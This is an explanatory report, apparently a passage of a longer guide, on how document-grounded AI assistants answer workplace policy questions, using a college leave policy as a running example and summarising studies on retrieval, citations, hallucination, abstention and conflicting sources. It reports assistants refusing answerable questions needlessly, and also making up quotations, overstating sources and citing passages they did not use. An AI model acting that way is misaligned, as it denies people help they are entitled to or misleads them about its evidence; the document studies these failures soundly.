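A graph can make counting harder. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that one graph method, HyperGraphRAG, couldn't count the documents that met a condition because its index no longer recorded where one document ended and the next began. Answering the manager's question about contractors requires that information.

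Estimates of what graph-based retrieval costs vary widely. *Text-Graph Synergy* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that a graph system called LightRAG used over 757 million tokens on one collection, against 62 million for plain retrieval. It considers such indexes impractical for libraries that change often. On another collection, however, *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) found that GraphRAG cost less overall than plain retrieval and did better, giving the model an average of 8,472 tokens of text against 13,139. In *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), GraphRAG's prompts grew from 7,800 to 40,000 tokens as the tasks became harder. For a library of three documents that fits in the context window, a graph is probably not worth building.

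### Agents that search again or open the files

An agent can search several times and use each result to decide what to look for next. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes one such system, A-RAG, which gives a model keyword search, semantic search and a way to read a full chunk. With tools like these, an assistant could find the leave table, see that it belongs to section 14.2, and search for "14.2". That second search could find the amendment even though the amendment never mentions leave.

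Other agents skip the index and work on the files directly with commands such as grep, which finds lines containing a given piece of text. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about stored conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, but the results also depended heavily on the software running the agent. Like other keyword searches, though, grep misses the handbook's "family leave" unless the agent searches for that term.

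*ScalableRAG* (2026) instructs the model to distrust a search with no results and to try at least three approaches before concluding that something isn't there. It also gives the model a tool that counts matching documents exactly. The count still depends on the search pattern, so a count for contractors could leave out a policy that says "external staff".

Agents can also fill up their context windows. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes an agent that replaces older search results with "[cleared]" when its window gets too full. If such an agent has to compare 60 policies, it may no longer have the text of the first ones when it reaches the last, unless it took notes on them.

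A recursive language model avoids much of this by keeping the library outside the context window. The model writes code to examine and divide the text, then calls itself on the pieces. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that the method handled inputs more than ten times the size of the window. With GPT-5, the typical gain across the paper's tests was 26 per cent over repeatedly condensing the text and 13 per cent over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a comparable cost.

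Ready-made assistants may already be gaining some of these abilities. When announcing Gemini Notebook in July, Woodward mentioned "a secure cloud computer", which could allow the assistant to open files with code. That phrase alone doesn't show that the assistant checks every source before giving a count. A user can ask any assistant to list every file it opened and what it found in each, then compare the list with the files in the library.

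## Whether the documents support the answer

Whether the college's assistant correctly answers an employee's question about leave involves four separate questions. An answer is supported if every claim in it follows from the text the model received. It is true if it matches the facts, which here are the college's current rules. It is complete if it covers every part of the question, including any condition that affects the person asking. It is correctly cited if each claim comes with a reference to a passage that supports it.

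An answer can have some of these properties and lack others. All the answers below are for the permanent employee with 18 months' service, who should get 16 weeks.

| Answer | Supported | True | Complete | Correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 weeks", citing the handbook's table, after the search missed the amendment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "16 weeks", with the right citations, then an uncited remark that federal law gives many employees 12 unpaid weeks | No | Yes | Yes | No |
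| "You get paid family leave", citing the handbook's table | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "16 weeks", citing only the 2019 memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first answer is the hardest to catch because it agrees with the page it cites. The third contains no errors, but it doesn't help someone planning a budget.

Researchers find the same gaps when they score these properties separately. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested software agents that answer from stored memories. The source material fully supported 77.7 per cent of the proposed system's answers, but only 73.2 per cent of all its answers were both fully supported and correct. A supported answer can be incorrect if, for instance, it leaves out some of the items the question asked for.

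### The argument that a closed library prevents invention

Many people expect an assistant restricted to uploaded files to be unable to make things up. In May 2026, Google told users of its assistant that it won't respond if the answer isn't in their sources. The title of a paper connected with the software company FlowX, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), promises even more. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a model's plausible statements that are false or have no basis in its sources.)

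The argument for this expectation has four premises:

1. The software read the relevant text correctly.
2. The search found that text and passed it to the model.
3. The model uses nothing else.
4. The answer says no more than the text does.

If all four premises hold, the answer contains nothing invented, but it can still be false. For example, if the college never uploaded its amendment, the assistant could satisfy every premise and wrongly answer "12 weeks".

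The first two premises often fail, as with the scanned memo and the missed footnote. The model can then respond that it found no answer instead of inventing one. But the failure often leaves it with a nearly relevant passage, and the outcome then depends on the other two premises.

Restricting an assistant to a library controls which files the software searches, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The model may not always follow an instruction to use only the documents.

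### Mixing in knowledge from training

It is hard to tell from an answer whether the model took a fact from the text or from its training, because the two usually agree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*. They asked a model a question, chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. Then they asked the question again. A model that gave the false value must have used the text, and one that repeated the original must have relied on its training. They discarded cases where the answer contained both values or neither.

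Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory. In one family, the rate rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model to 13.3 per cent for the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, nearly double that of a similarly sized model from the other family.

The rate also depended on how far the false year was from the real one. One mid-sized model relied on memory for 4.6 per cent of claims when the year was off by 2 to 5 years, and for 16.3 per cent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. The model apparently relied less on the text when it looked implausible. An assistant may therefore be more likely to get an unusually generous leave policy wrong than an ordinary one, although the study tested only questions based on Wikipedia and other web text. As with skipped searches, the risk is greatest when a question has a well-known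 general answer.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest model gave a more useful answer, which included both the false value from the text and the value from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The researchers didn't count these cases as answers from memory. A college would probably welcome this behaviour, since it would alert staff to a typing error in a policy. All six models were much smaller than those in commercial products, so a separate test is needed before applying the rates or the rise with size to ChatGPT or Claude.

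### Saying more than the text says

A model can use only the documents and still overstate them. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) studied this with a journalism task in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, about half of them news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT's projects could hold only 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers while the others gave 15 each. One of the researchers checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

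Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement: 4 of ChatGPT's 10, 6 of Gemini's 15 and 2 of NotebookLM's 15. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rate for each is 40 per cent.) Errors clustered within answers, and Gemini's faulty answers averaged four each.

The tools rarely invented people or numbers, but they did make up several quotations. In most errors, they overstated what the documents said. Sometimes they presented an attributed opinion as fact, turning a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Similarly, if committee minutes record that the head of Human Resources thinks staff on leave should keep their parking permits, the college's assistant might tell an employee, "You keep your parking permit while on leave." The tools also described documents in ways the text didn't justify,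 such as calling an article "written for a general audience".

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its use of retrieval with citations. That may be right, but ChatGPT also used retrieval, and the tools ran on different models. The sample is also very small. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as 6 out of 15 versus 2 out of 15 would occur by chance about one time in five. The researchers call the findings directional. The products have changed since the summer of 2025, so the kinds of error are now more useful than the error rates.

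Overgeneralising means dropping a condition or strengthening a claim. "Permanent staff with one to two years' service get 16 weeks" becomes "Staff get 16 weeks", which is wrong for anyone on a fixed-term contract. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) includes some examples. Of 59 errors that a doctor confirmed, 6 applied a correct statement to too wide or too narrow a group of patients. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance from "should be considered" to "is recommended". The model wrote those answers without seeing the guidelines, so these examples don't show how often a model makes such errors when it has the text.

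Errors from wrongly combining two passages are harder to notice because both passages are real. The college's amendment raises leave for permanent staff from 12 weeks to 16, and the handbook's footnote gives fixed-term staff 6. A model might increase fixed-term leave by the same proportion and answer 8 weeks. No current document supports that answer, but anyone who searched the library to confirm it would find an 8 in the 2019 memo.

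*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) shows that some models are much less accurate when they have to combine documents. Qwen3 14B, a mid-sized model, correctly answered 83 per cent of questions about a single document and 44 per cent of those that needed several. For the best model, GLM 4.5, the figures were 98 and 96 per cent. Some of the wrong answers came from missed documents or bad arithmetic, so the gap is an upper limit on the errors caused by false connections between documents.

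An answer can also mislead even when every sentence is accurate. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a report may quote real pages correctly but include only those that fit one account. Suppose a manager asks whether the college supports flexible working. If the assistant quotes three favourable policies and leaves out the one that lets department heads refuse, every quotation will pass a check.

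### What the published rates count

Published error rates range from about 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | An answer with at least one unsupported statement | 13% for NotebookLM, 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Abbas and colleagues | A claim that comes from memory and not from the retrieved text | 1% to 16% |
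| Roig | A specific answer to a question about something the documents don't contain | 1% for the best model, about 25% for the median |

An assistant's error rate is much higher when measured per answer than per claim, and a company could truthfully report either number. If 2 per cent of claims are wrong and each answer contains ten claims, about 18 per cent of answers will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent.

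*EvidenT* (2026), a study of a workplace assistant, defines "hallucination" even more narrowly, as a citation to a document that the search didn't return. This measure doesn't count cases where the assistant misstates a document that the search did return.

Roig's rates come from 35 open models and documents that software generated from a database, so the right answers were known exactly. The rates are for unanswerable questions, and the risk on ordinary questions is higher for some models and lower for others. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 per cent of the single-document questions at its best overall setting, but made up an answer to 53 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Models usually made up answers more often when the texts were longer. With 200,000 tokens of documents, all 11 models tested did so more than 10 per cent of the time. However, the five models with the lowest rates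 on 32,000 tokens weren't among those 11, so this result is weak evidence of how the best models would perform.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a larger test of whether models keep to a document. It has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The topics include finance, medicine and law. The test has no search step, so it measures only how the model uses text it is given.

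Version 2 uses the same examples with new judges. According to Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, two language models decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer. An evasive answer also fails, even if the document supports it, so "You get paid family leave" would score nothing. The December 2025 results included these scores:

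| Model | Answers that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. These models are now a year old, and today's are stronger in most respects, but the results suggest that a new model may not keep to documents better than the last.

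The scores depend heavily on the judges. When the test began in December 2024, the top score was 83.6 per cent. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8 per cent for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently under the old judges. With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 per cent on the same examples. The preview may have differed from the final model, but stricter judging probably explains much of the drop.

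The new judges also disagree with people fairly often. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The figures imply that one judge passed about half of the answers that people had failed, and the other passed about a third. The judges also failed 17 and 27 per cent of the answers that people had passed. Google runs the test, competes in it, and supplies one of the two judges. A gap of 20 points between models is probably real, but a gap of 2 or 3 points isn't a good reason to choose one assistant over another.

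### Citation precision and recall

Citations let the employee check an answer if they are in the right places. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines two measures that researchers use to score citations. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that follow from the passages cited for them. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence. Because one sentence can contain several claims, some newer methods count claims instead, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). The following example also counts claims.

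Suppose the college's assistant makes five claims in reply to the employee.

| Claim | Passages cited | Do they support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| You get 16 weeks of paid family leave. | Leave table, amendment | Yes, together |
| This is the rate for one to two years' service. | Leave table | Yes |
| The college keeps paying into your pension. | Pension section, 2019 memo | Yes, but the memo adds nothing |
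| Fixed-term staff get 6 weeks. | Amendment | No, the figure is in the footnote |
| Apply on form HR-27. | None | No citation |

The cited passages support three of the five claims, so recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60 per cent. Four of the six citations help: both for the first claim, the only one for the second, and the pension section for the third. Precision is therefore 4 ÷ 6 = 67 per cent. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 ÷ (0.60 + 0.67), or about 63 per cent.

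Low recall leaves the employee to look up some claims without a link, and low precision wastes time on links to pages that don't help. An assistant can raise recall by attaching every retrieved passage to every sentence, but this lowers precision, so neither figure is very informative alone.

Neither measures whether the claims are true. If the first claim were "You get 12 weeks of paid family leave" and cited only the table, recall would still be 60 per cent. The fourth and fifth claims could be true, and the handbook could support them, but they lower the score only because the citation is wrong or missing.

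Researchers usually calculate these scores with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced the usual benchmark, compared the model's judgements with people's. The judgements matched 85.1 per cent of the time on recall and 77.6 per cent on precision. When the model marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only about two-thirds of the time, because the model couldn't recognise passages that support part of a sentence. Published precision scores from this method may therefore be too low.

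### A source that supports a claim and a source the model used

A cited passage may support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped to produce it. In the paper's example of what it calls post-rationalisation, a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a passage that agrees. The citation may be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

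To test whether a model cites passages just because their words match its answer, researchers had Command R+ answer real search queries from five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of another passage, and asked again. The phrase gave that passage no real evidence, so a citation to it would suggest word matching. Among answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when it was a random passage, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the first answer had cited it for something else.

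In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a control that measured how often the model cited the passage with no phrase added. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead.

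With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set of web questions. These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57 per cent, partly because that figure leaves out answers that no longer contained the original statement. Including those answers would lower it only to between 36 and 40 per cent, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models and prompts.

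The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these 100 per cent of the time with nothing added, because the researchers had selected them for having been cited. Counting every citation to such a passage would therefore make post-rationalisation look very common even if there were none. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55 per cent is hard to interpret unless they matched each citation strictly to its claim.

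Both studies measure how easily a few matching words can get a document cited, not how many ordinary citations are wrong. That could matter in a library where many documents repeat the same phrases, as policies do. "Paid family leave" may appear in the parking rules, the pension guide and the minutes, and the assistant could cite any of them as the source for the 16 weeks.

For an employee who opens the cited page, whether the documents support the answer matters more than where the model got it. If the amendment and the table together give 16 weeks, the answer is supported, even if the model got it elsewhere. The answer's origin matters more to the builder, because an assistant that answers "12 weeks" from general knowledge and cites the handbook will look reliable until the college changes its policy, and may then keep answering "12 weeks".

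### Quotations and number checks

Asking the assistant for exact quotations can expose parsing errors and also helps catch invented claims, because anyone who searches the file for a made-up quotation won't find it. People do need to search, since Hagar and colleagues found fabricated quotations even in answers based on uploaded documents. Quotations also make overgeneralising easier to spot. If the claim is "Staff get 16 weeks" and the quotation begins "Permanent employees with one to two years' service", the employee can see that the assistant left out the eligibility conditions.

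A quotation doesn't show what other documents contain, and an exact quotation of the handbook's 12 weeks is still out of date. A better instruction would also ask for the document's title and date and, if the passage reports an opinion, the name of the person who holds it. Asking for the name addresses one of the two main kinds of overstatement Hagar and colleagues found, though they didn't test whether it works.

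Software can check the numbers in a claim without interpreting the claim, by testing whether each number also appears in the cited passage. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* describes a similar system that matches values against the source, exactly or approximately, and checks the arithmetic between them.

Results from Abbas and colleagues suggest that this simple check is worth having. They tried a model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and it was no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from those based on the text. Yet with one mid-sized model, the claimed value was missing from the cited passage for all 35 claims from memory and present for 96.5 per cent of the cited claims from the text, so comparing the values would have caught all 35 and wrongly flagged about 13 others. The experiment made this easy by ensuring that memory and text disagreed.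 The check also doesn't test whether a number applies to the right person, so it would accept "12 weeks" as an answer to a fixed-term employee.

### Automatic claim checking

A more ambitious remedy is to check each claim with a second model and correct the bad ones. Masimov and colleagues tested this on 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory so that there would be errors to find. Software split each answer into separate claims and retrieved five guideline passages for each claim. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds.

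The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker refuted in the first round. Only 284 were real errors, so the checker's count was about twice the actual number. In 235 cases the checker was wrong, and another 50 claims were correct according to other sources. The remaining 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36 to 41 per cent of the 59 distinct errors that the doctor later confirmed, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 per cent. Automatic rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors among the claims still flagged at the end.

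Masimov and colleagues report that real errors remained in only 1.7 per cent of final answers. That figure counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end, so it leaves out errors that the checker had accepted. In a blind review of 100 accepted claims, the doctor found 5 wrong. After allowing for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2 per cent of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. That is about 450 wrong claims (plausible range about 95 to 960), or roughly one for every four answers. The share of final answers with an error was therefore probably well above 1.7 per cent.

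For the college, a checker that only flags answers is safer than one that rewrites them. If the checker has only the handbook, it will mark the correct answer of 16 weeks as wrong, and one that rewrites answers will change it to 12. If it only flags the answer, a person who knows about the amendment can dismiss the flag.

A second checker can help reviewers decide which claims to read first. GPT-5.4 rechecked 300 accepted claims and flagged 11, of which 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 chosen at random from the rest. Running the main checker three times cost under 2 cents per answer in the study, which is affordable for a staff assistant. The college could then have someone in Human Resources read only the claims on which the checks disagree and every answer that gives an amount of leave or pay.

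## Missing, conflicting and outdated documents

If the college's assistant gives no answer, an employee can't tell whether the college has no such rule or the search missed it. Even when the assistant does answer, another document may contradict the answer without the employee knowing. Four different situations can produce these replies, and each needs its own response.

| What the library holds | Example | Right response |
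|---|---|---|
| No answer | Nobody uploaded a sabbatical policy | "I found nothing about sabbaticals in these documents", with the name of someone to ask |
| An answer that the search missed | The pension rule mentions only "this period", never "parental leave" | Search again in other words, then list what it searched for |
| Part of an answer | The employee asks how long leave lasts and whether it can be split, but the documents give only the length | Give the length with its source, and state that the documents don't cover splitting |
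| Answers that conflict | 8, 12 and 16 weeks | Follow the document that replaces the others or, if none does, list each figure with its source and date |

When a search returns no text containing the answer, the policy may be missing from the library or the search may have missed the passage. The model receives the same input in both cases. After one search, it can justifiably write "I found nothing about sabbaticals", but not "The college has no sabbatical policy", because that would require reading the whole library.

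A reply that declines to answer from the documents is called an abstention, though researchers define the term differently. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions. *MARO* (2026) discusses "partial abstention", in which a reply declines and then answers anyway, as in "The documents don't mention sabbaticals, but staff usually get half pay." An employee will probably remember the half pay, so a college should treat that reply as an unsupported answer.

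### Why a search almost always returns something

A search ranks passages, so one will come first even when none is relevant. If an employee asks about sabbaticals and the handbook doesn't cover them, its rules on study leave will probably come first, and a model could easily base its answer on them.

A minimum relevance score would keep some of these passages out. In August 2026, the guide to OpenAI's older developer tools gave a default minimum of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model received every result with "any level of relevance". The newer tools may have a different default. Developers could raise the minimum, but OpenAI warned that this might leave out relevant passages.

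Suppose the study leave passage scores 0.45 for the sabbatical question. For the parental leave question, the leave table scores 0.60 and the amendment, which reads only "In section 14.2, replace 12 with 16", scores 0.20. A minimum score of 0.50 blocks the study leave passage, but it also blocks the amendment, so the assistant gives the outdated answer, "12 weeks". A minimum low enough to admit the amendment also admits the study leave passage. Rewriting the amendment in full sentences is a better fix than any minimum score because it would raise the amendment's score.

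### Sufficient context

A passage can be highly relevant and still not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. If the question is ambiguous, the text must also make clear which meaning applies.

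Software can apply this test before the assistant replies, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. This also means sufficient text can be wrong. The handbook's table is sufficient for the employee's question because it gives a definite figure of 12 weeks. If the search also returns an undated note that gives 16 weeks, the text becomes insufficient, because nothing shows which figure applies. If the note states that it replaces the table, the text is sufficient again.

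Joren and colleagues gave five models 115 deliberately difficult questions, each with retrieved text. People had labelled the text sufficient to answer the question in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. The figures below are percentages, and the remaining answers were correct.

| Model | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text | Abstained, sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
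| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 53.8 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2 | 73.1 | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 61.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 |

When the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, the models gave a wrong answer 15 to 40 per cent of the time. Even the best of them answered instead of abstaining in more than a quarter of these cases. The models date from 2024 and the set of questions was small, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

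Models also seem less likely to abstain when they have retrieved text, so a model that readily declines to answer in an ordinary chat may not do so when working from documents. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions with no text and 66.1 per cent with insufficient text. The text may not explain the whole rise, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those for which the search found too little, which may be harder. But *MARO* cites another study in which adding search reduced abstention on unanswerable questions.

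On public benchmarks, models correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions for which the text was insufficient, sometimes from training and sometimes by guessing between two options. A simple rule of refusing all such questions would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent. A college loses less by refusing, since a lucky guess about its leave policy is of little use without a document to support it.

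The sufficiency test can also trigger another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system in which one component compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, then identifies what is missing. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes" and "adverse events".

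Google's system answered 90.1 per cent of 824 questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. The score compares answers with known correct ones, so it doesn't measure how often the system gives up when it should. Still, searching again is the most direct remedy for a missed passage. In the college's case, a second search for "pension contributions during family leave" might find the rule that refers to the leave only as "this period".

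### Google's statement and a test of refusals

According to Google's help page, NotebookLM won't respond if the answer isn't in the sources. In a test, a different Google product, the File Search tool for developers, did nearly the opposite.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and uploaded all the documents to three services. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions to test whether the services would decline to answer, and asked every question three times, so each service had 54 chances to decline. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

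| Service | Answered with no answer in the library | Of those, wrong | Declined with an answer in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini File Search | 53 of 54 (98%) | 20 | under 1% |
| OpenAI file search | 12 of 54 (22%) | 6 | about 2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (17%) | 3 | about 10% |

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they released their logs, and their product didn't get the best overall score. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is one question out of 18, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap between Gemini and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. Unlike CustomGPT.ai, Gemini also had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

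Gemini answered most of these questions correctly because they concerned public facts it had learned in training. It can't have learned a college's sabbatical policy that way. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, the same behaviour would probably produce invented answers on private documents, but they didn't test this. They also used a fast Gemini model with minimal reasoning. Their results don't refute Google's statement about NotebookLM, but they are a good reason to check it with a few questions whose answers aren't in the library.

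Most of CustomGPT.ai's needless refusals came from failed searches. In 258 of 289 cases, the search returned no sources even though the answer was in the library, so the service was right to decline given what it had. Better wording in the documents would help more in those cases than a model that answers more readily.

Which assistant did best in the test also depends on the scoring. Gemini had the highest plain accuracy, at 96.8 per cent. Do Rosario and colleagues then gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer or for any answer to one of the 18 questions. OpenAI came first under this rule. An answer to an ordinary question with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.8. With a penalty of 9, that threshold rises to 0.9 and Gemini drops to last. A college might reasonably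 choose the higher penalty for questions about pay and leave.

When NotebookLM gives no answer, the sources may still contain one. Google lists vague questions and safety flags among the causes. Violent or sexual content in a source can trigger these flags, so a college's harassment policy could plausibly set one off.

### Needless refusals

An assistant that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so a refusal rate is useful only alongside the rate of needless refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for more than 30 models. They took questions that strong models could answer and altered the question or the supporting text, for example by removing a key fact or inserting a contradiction. Some changes were mild enough that a good model should still answer.

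Claude Sonnet 4 did best with short, single-document material, correctly refusing in 73.0 per cent of the cases. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1 per cent. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so a model that replied "information missing" when two passages contradicted each other got no credit.

GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 per cent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 per cent of those it should have answered. The answerable questions contained small deliberate flaws, so it probably refuses ordinary questions much less often. Models that missed fewer refusals generally refused more questions needlessly. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason improved its refusals by less than a point.

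Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the problem was something else. At the college, an employee might then read "The documents don't state how much leave you get" when the documents give two figures. The employee would look for another document instead of asking Human Resources which figure applies.

The search method also affects how often an assistant refuses to answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested agents on three collections after removing the passages that contained the answers. An agent using hybrid search refused 76.7 per cent of the questions and answered 12.8 per cent wrongly. An agent that searched with explicit word conditions refused 82.8 per cent and answered 8.3 per cent wrongly. According to the paper, repeated failures to match a required word are clear evidence that the answer is missing, while hybrid search keeps returning related text. This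 explanation fits the sabbatical example, although strict word searches also miss synonyms.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen weeks

Suppose the college has run OCR on its 2019 memo, so that all three documents are readable. The memo gives 8 weeks, the handbook gives 12, and the amendment replaces 12 with 16. The search may return any of seven combinations of these documents, from a single one to all three. Only the two combinations that include both the handbook and the amendment clearly support 16 weeks. The amendment on its own doesn't show what the 16 refers to.

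The combination of the memo and the handbook is the most misleading. A model that detects the conflict and uses the newer document would answer "12 weeks, which replaces the 8 weeks in the 2019 memo". Because this answer appears to account for outdated documents, the employee would have even less reason to suspect that a document newer than the handbook exists.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which had experts label the search results for 458 questions, argues that how an assistant should respond to differing sources depends on why they differ. Its categories, reproduced in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), include complementary and outdated information. If the documents give 16 weeks for permanent staff and 6 for fixed-term staff, the figures are complementary and there is no conflict to resolve. The assistant should give the figure that applies or ask which group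 the employee belongs to. If the documents give 12 and 16 weeks for the same group, the 12-week figure is outdated and the assistant should answer 16.

If two current policies give different figures and neither replaces the other, choosing one is a guess. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) treats reporting a conflict as a correct outcome, separate from answering and refusing. Its "false answer rate" is the share of cases in which a model should have refused or reported a conflict but gave an ordinary answer.

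Conflicting documents are common, at least on the open web. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research in which searches returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of general questions, even unambiguous ones, and models often ignored the conflict and answered with too much confidence.

### Why similarity can't pick the current version

Similarity search compares the wording of a question with the wording of a passage. Two versions of a parental leave rule that differ only in granting 12 or 16 weeks will have nearly the same embedding, and the question "How much parental leave do I get?" contains no date that could favour either. Similarity also doesn't show which document has authority. A line in committee minutes proposing 18 weeks could match the question better than the policy does, and it might also be newer.

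Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested search on invented workplace policies, including parental leave, with four versions of each. For questions about the current value, ranking by similarity alone put an outdated passage first 35 per cent of the time and the right one first 50 per cent of the time. Xu then tried a score weighted 60 per cent on similarity and 40 per cent on freshness, with freshness halving every 30 days. Outdated passages then came first only 6.7 per cent of the time, but the right passage came first only 60 per cent of the time, so adding freshness had evidently replaced some outdated passages with other wrong ones. The test used a simple word-matching search and counted only the top result, so a modern assistant might do better.

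Freshness can also carry too little weight to rank the newer document first. Suppose the handbook is two years old with a similarity of 0.8, and the amendment is two months old with a similarity of 0.5. The handbook's freshness is almost zero, so it scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The amendment's freshness is 0.25, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40 and still ranks lower. Policies also don't become less valid every month, and a rule from 2015 still applies if nobody has replaced it.

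Labelling each passage with its version works much better when the question points to a particular version. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersionRAG* with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. Plain retrieval got 34 to 58 per cent right, depending on the model. Their full system, which also records what changed between versions, got 84 to 94 per cent. With one model, identifying the right document and version and searching only there was enough to raise accuracy from 40.5 to 85.5 per cent. On amended British laws, plain retrieval got 21 to 26 per cent right and the full system got 68 to 75 per cent.

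The record of changes mattered for questions such as "When did this feature appear?" If the college uploaded complete handbooks for 2025 and 2026, neither might mention that leave had increased. The system compares the two versions in advance and records any changes. Without that record, when the system failed on questions about changes, it usually gave a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining.

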